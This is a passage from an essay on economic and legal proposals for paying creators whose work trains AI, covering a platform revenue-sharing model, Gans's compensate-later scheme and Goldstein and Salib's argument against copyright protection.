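Paying contributors might also speed up their replacement. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform like Shutterstock, which sells people's pictures and pictures from an AI system trained on them. Two illustrators use the platform, and one draws better than the other. Each can leave and take her training data. Customers differ in taste, and the AI can match any taste exactly.

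The table uses their formulas with invented figures for 1,000 customers. The illustrators get half the revenue from their own pictures. When the platform has to pay for training, they also share half the revenue from AI pictures. The weaker illustrator needs to earn at least $400 for staying to be worthwhile.

| | Before AI | AI, no payment for training | AI, with payment for training |
|---|---|---|---|
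| Price of an illustrator's picture | $3.50 | $4.00 | $7.50 |
| Price of an AI picture | None on sale | $7.00 | $7.00 |
| Weaker illustrator's sales | 250 | 200 | 0 |
| Stronger illustrator's sales | 450 | 400 | 50 |
| AI pictures sold | 0 | 400 | 950 |
| Weaker illustrator's income | $438 | $400 | $1,663 |
| Stronger illustrator's income | $788 | $800 | $1,850 |
| Platform's income | $1,225 | $4,000 | $3,513 |

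If the platform doesn't pay for training, it would like to sell more AI pictures, because it keeps the whole $7. It could push customers towards them by charging more for the illustrators' pictures. But at $5 the weaker illustrator would sell only 100 pictures and earn $250, so she would leave, and the AI would get worse without her data. The platform therefore keeps the price of the illustrators' pictures at $4.

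If the platform pays an illustrator a share of its AI revenue, she will stay even without customers. The platform can then raise the price of the illustrators' pictures until almost everybody buys from the AI, even though the AI is no better or cheaper than before. As AI improves, a platform that pays for training keeps raising that price until neither illustrator sells anything, while one that doesn't pay doesn't reduce their sales.

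Both illustrators earn more than twice as much with payment, and total welfare in the model rises because more customers get a picture that suits them exactly. Customers lose overall, since those who liked the $4 pictures have to pay more. The platform loses too, so in this example it would pay only if the law required it. But the weaker illustrator now depends entirely on the platform's revenue share, and if that share were cut, she would have no customers to fall back on. She may also miss having clients, as Parr's points about the value of work suggest.

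The result depends on the strong assumptions that the platform's AI can't earn anything without the illustrators' data and that either illustrator can do serious damage by leaving. On a real platform with hundreds of millions of pictures, one illustrator's departure makes almost no difference. The platform might worry about thousands of people leaving at once, but it has little reason to keep prices low for any one of them. So most contributors would lose little protection by being paid.

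Ana has even less of it, because she can't withdraw her drawings from a finished model, and the developer doesn't sell her pictures or set their price. The argument is a warning for stock libraries and music services, but it gives hardly any reason to oppose a levy on companies that trained on the open web.

Luo and colleagues also changed their model's assumptions. If getting a good picture out of the AI takes enough effort, some customers go back to the illustrators. If the platform pays more for data that improves the AI more, the weaker illustrator may earn too little to stay. This is a problem for supporters of payment by measured value, because it could leave her with neither customers nor a dividend.

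### Training first and paying for losses later

In *How should we deal with copyright and AI?*, the University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans proposes that developers of large models train on anything they like without asking, then compensate creators whose businesses suffer. They would pay lost profits, meaning what the creator would have earned if the AI had never existed, minus what she earns now. Gans would keep ordinary copyright when a developer trains on a small amount of particular work, because the two sides can find each other and negotiate. Under this rule, the hobbyist who used Hollie Mengert's pictures would have had to ask her.

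In *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2024) models what a developer owes an author when its AI sometimes reproduces or imitates a work well enough that people don't buy it. For example, a novel might have 10,000 potential readers, whose valuations are spread evenly from nothing to $20. The author earns the most by charging $10, at which price half of them buy it and she makes $50,000. If readers have a 30% chance of getting the same thing from an AI, each is willing to pay 30% less. Her best price falls to $7 and she makes $35,000, so the developer owes her the $15,000 difference.

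Nobody knows before training which authors will suffer such losses. A strict copyright rule would keep useful books out of the training data, while having no rule would leave authors who suffer losses with less reason to write. If the developer instead compensates authors afterwards, it can use everything, and authors get a kind of insurance. In Gans's model this can do more good overall than either alternative, provided the payments don't bankrupt the developer. To save on administration, the developer would compensate only losses above a threshold.

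If the scheme covers only people whose work was in the training set, it would pay Ana but not Ben or Chloe. No other proposal here would do that, because only this one requires both contribution and loss. But the use of her drawings made no difference to Ana's income, so it is hard to justify paying her, and she would get nothing if she had to prove otherwise. The novelist whose book an AI imitates has a much better case.

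Claiming would also be expensive. *Involuntary Credit* (Brinsa, 2026) criticises a new version of the proposal, which Gans published in October 2026, because a novelist would have to hire experts to show why her income fell and pay them with royalties she hasn't received. Gans admits that smaller creators may struggle to get what they are owed under the scheme. Pasquale and Sun cite an average cost of $278,000 for taking one American copyright case from the early stages through appeal, so it wouldn't be worth bringing one to recover $15,000. Creators could share the cost by claiming together, with evidence about a whole trade's income, but then the payment would look a lot like a levy.

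Brinsa's other worry is timing. Gans has also filed a brief in the lawsuits against OpenAI, based on the same ideas about market harm. A court could accept that training is fair use, but the payments would need a new law from Congress. If Congress never passed one, creators would have lost their claim over training and received nothing for it.

### Copyright as welfare

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Copyright Should Not Protect Artists From Artificial Intelligence*, want governments to help people who lose work to AI, but they think copyright is a bad way to do it. They argue that copyright might help illustrators but does nothing for customer-service workers replaced by chatbots. It also makes AI companies bear a cost that the whole public should share, which slows down AI and delays its benefits, although they accept that a slower pace might be safer. And it restricts the use of ideas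 that everyone could otherwise share for free. They would prefer something like a universal basic income funded by general taxes.

This argument is convincing about Ana's lost commissions, since Ben needs help as much as she does. It doesn't apply to Chloe, who isn't asking for help. A plumber can bill a customer even though the bill does nothing for unemployed plumbers. But the plumber had an agreement with the customer, so Chloe still has to show that the developer owes her something.

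Goldstein and Salib deny that contributing to an AI system is enough to earn a share of its profits. Anthropic's janitors, the accountants at the company that makes its chips, and the parents of its engineers all helped to make its models possible, and none of them gets a share. But the janitors and accountants got the wages they agreed to, and the parents were raising children, not supplying a company. Goldstein and Salib's comparison with the Velvet Underground is harder to answer. The band influenced much more successful musicians and earned nothing from those musicians' records, just as illustrators earn nothing from the art students who learn from them.

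They also argue that writers don't need protection from AI training to keep them writing. People will go on buying human poems if AI writes bad ones, and the public no longer needs to encourage poets if AI writes good ones. They admit an exception if AI can imitate any style but can't invent one. News is a more common exception, since a chatbot can rewrite a reporter's story about a hearing but can't attend the hearing. *Market Design for AI* (2026) describes this as the free-rider problem that copyright exists to reduce, and predicts that it will get worse as people go to AI platforms instead of the original source.

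Goldstein and Salib reply that AI companies can hire people to produce any new material they need. But *Market Design for AI* points out that when only a few companies are buying, they can push down the price and settle for lower quality. This is a good reason to protect people who produce news now, though it isn't a reason to protect old drawings.

A levy avoids some of these objections because it doesn't let anybody block the use of an idea. Developers would still have to pay, though, and people without copyrights would still be left out if the money went only to copyright owners. The customer-support agents whose chats trained a tool contributed as directly as Ana did, but they don't own the chats. So copyright is too selective even if payment should depend on contribution. Posner and Weyl's proposal to pay for data as labor could have covered the agents.
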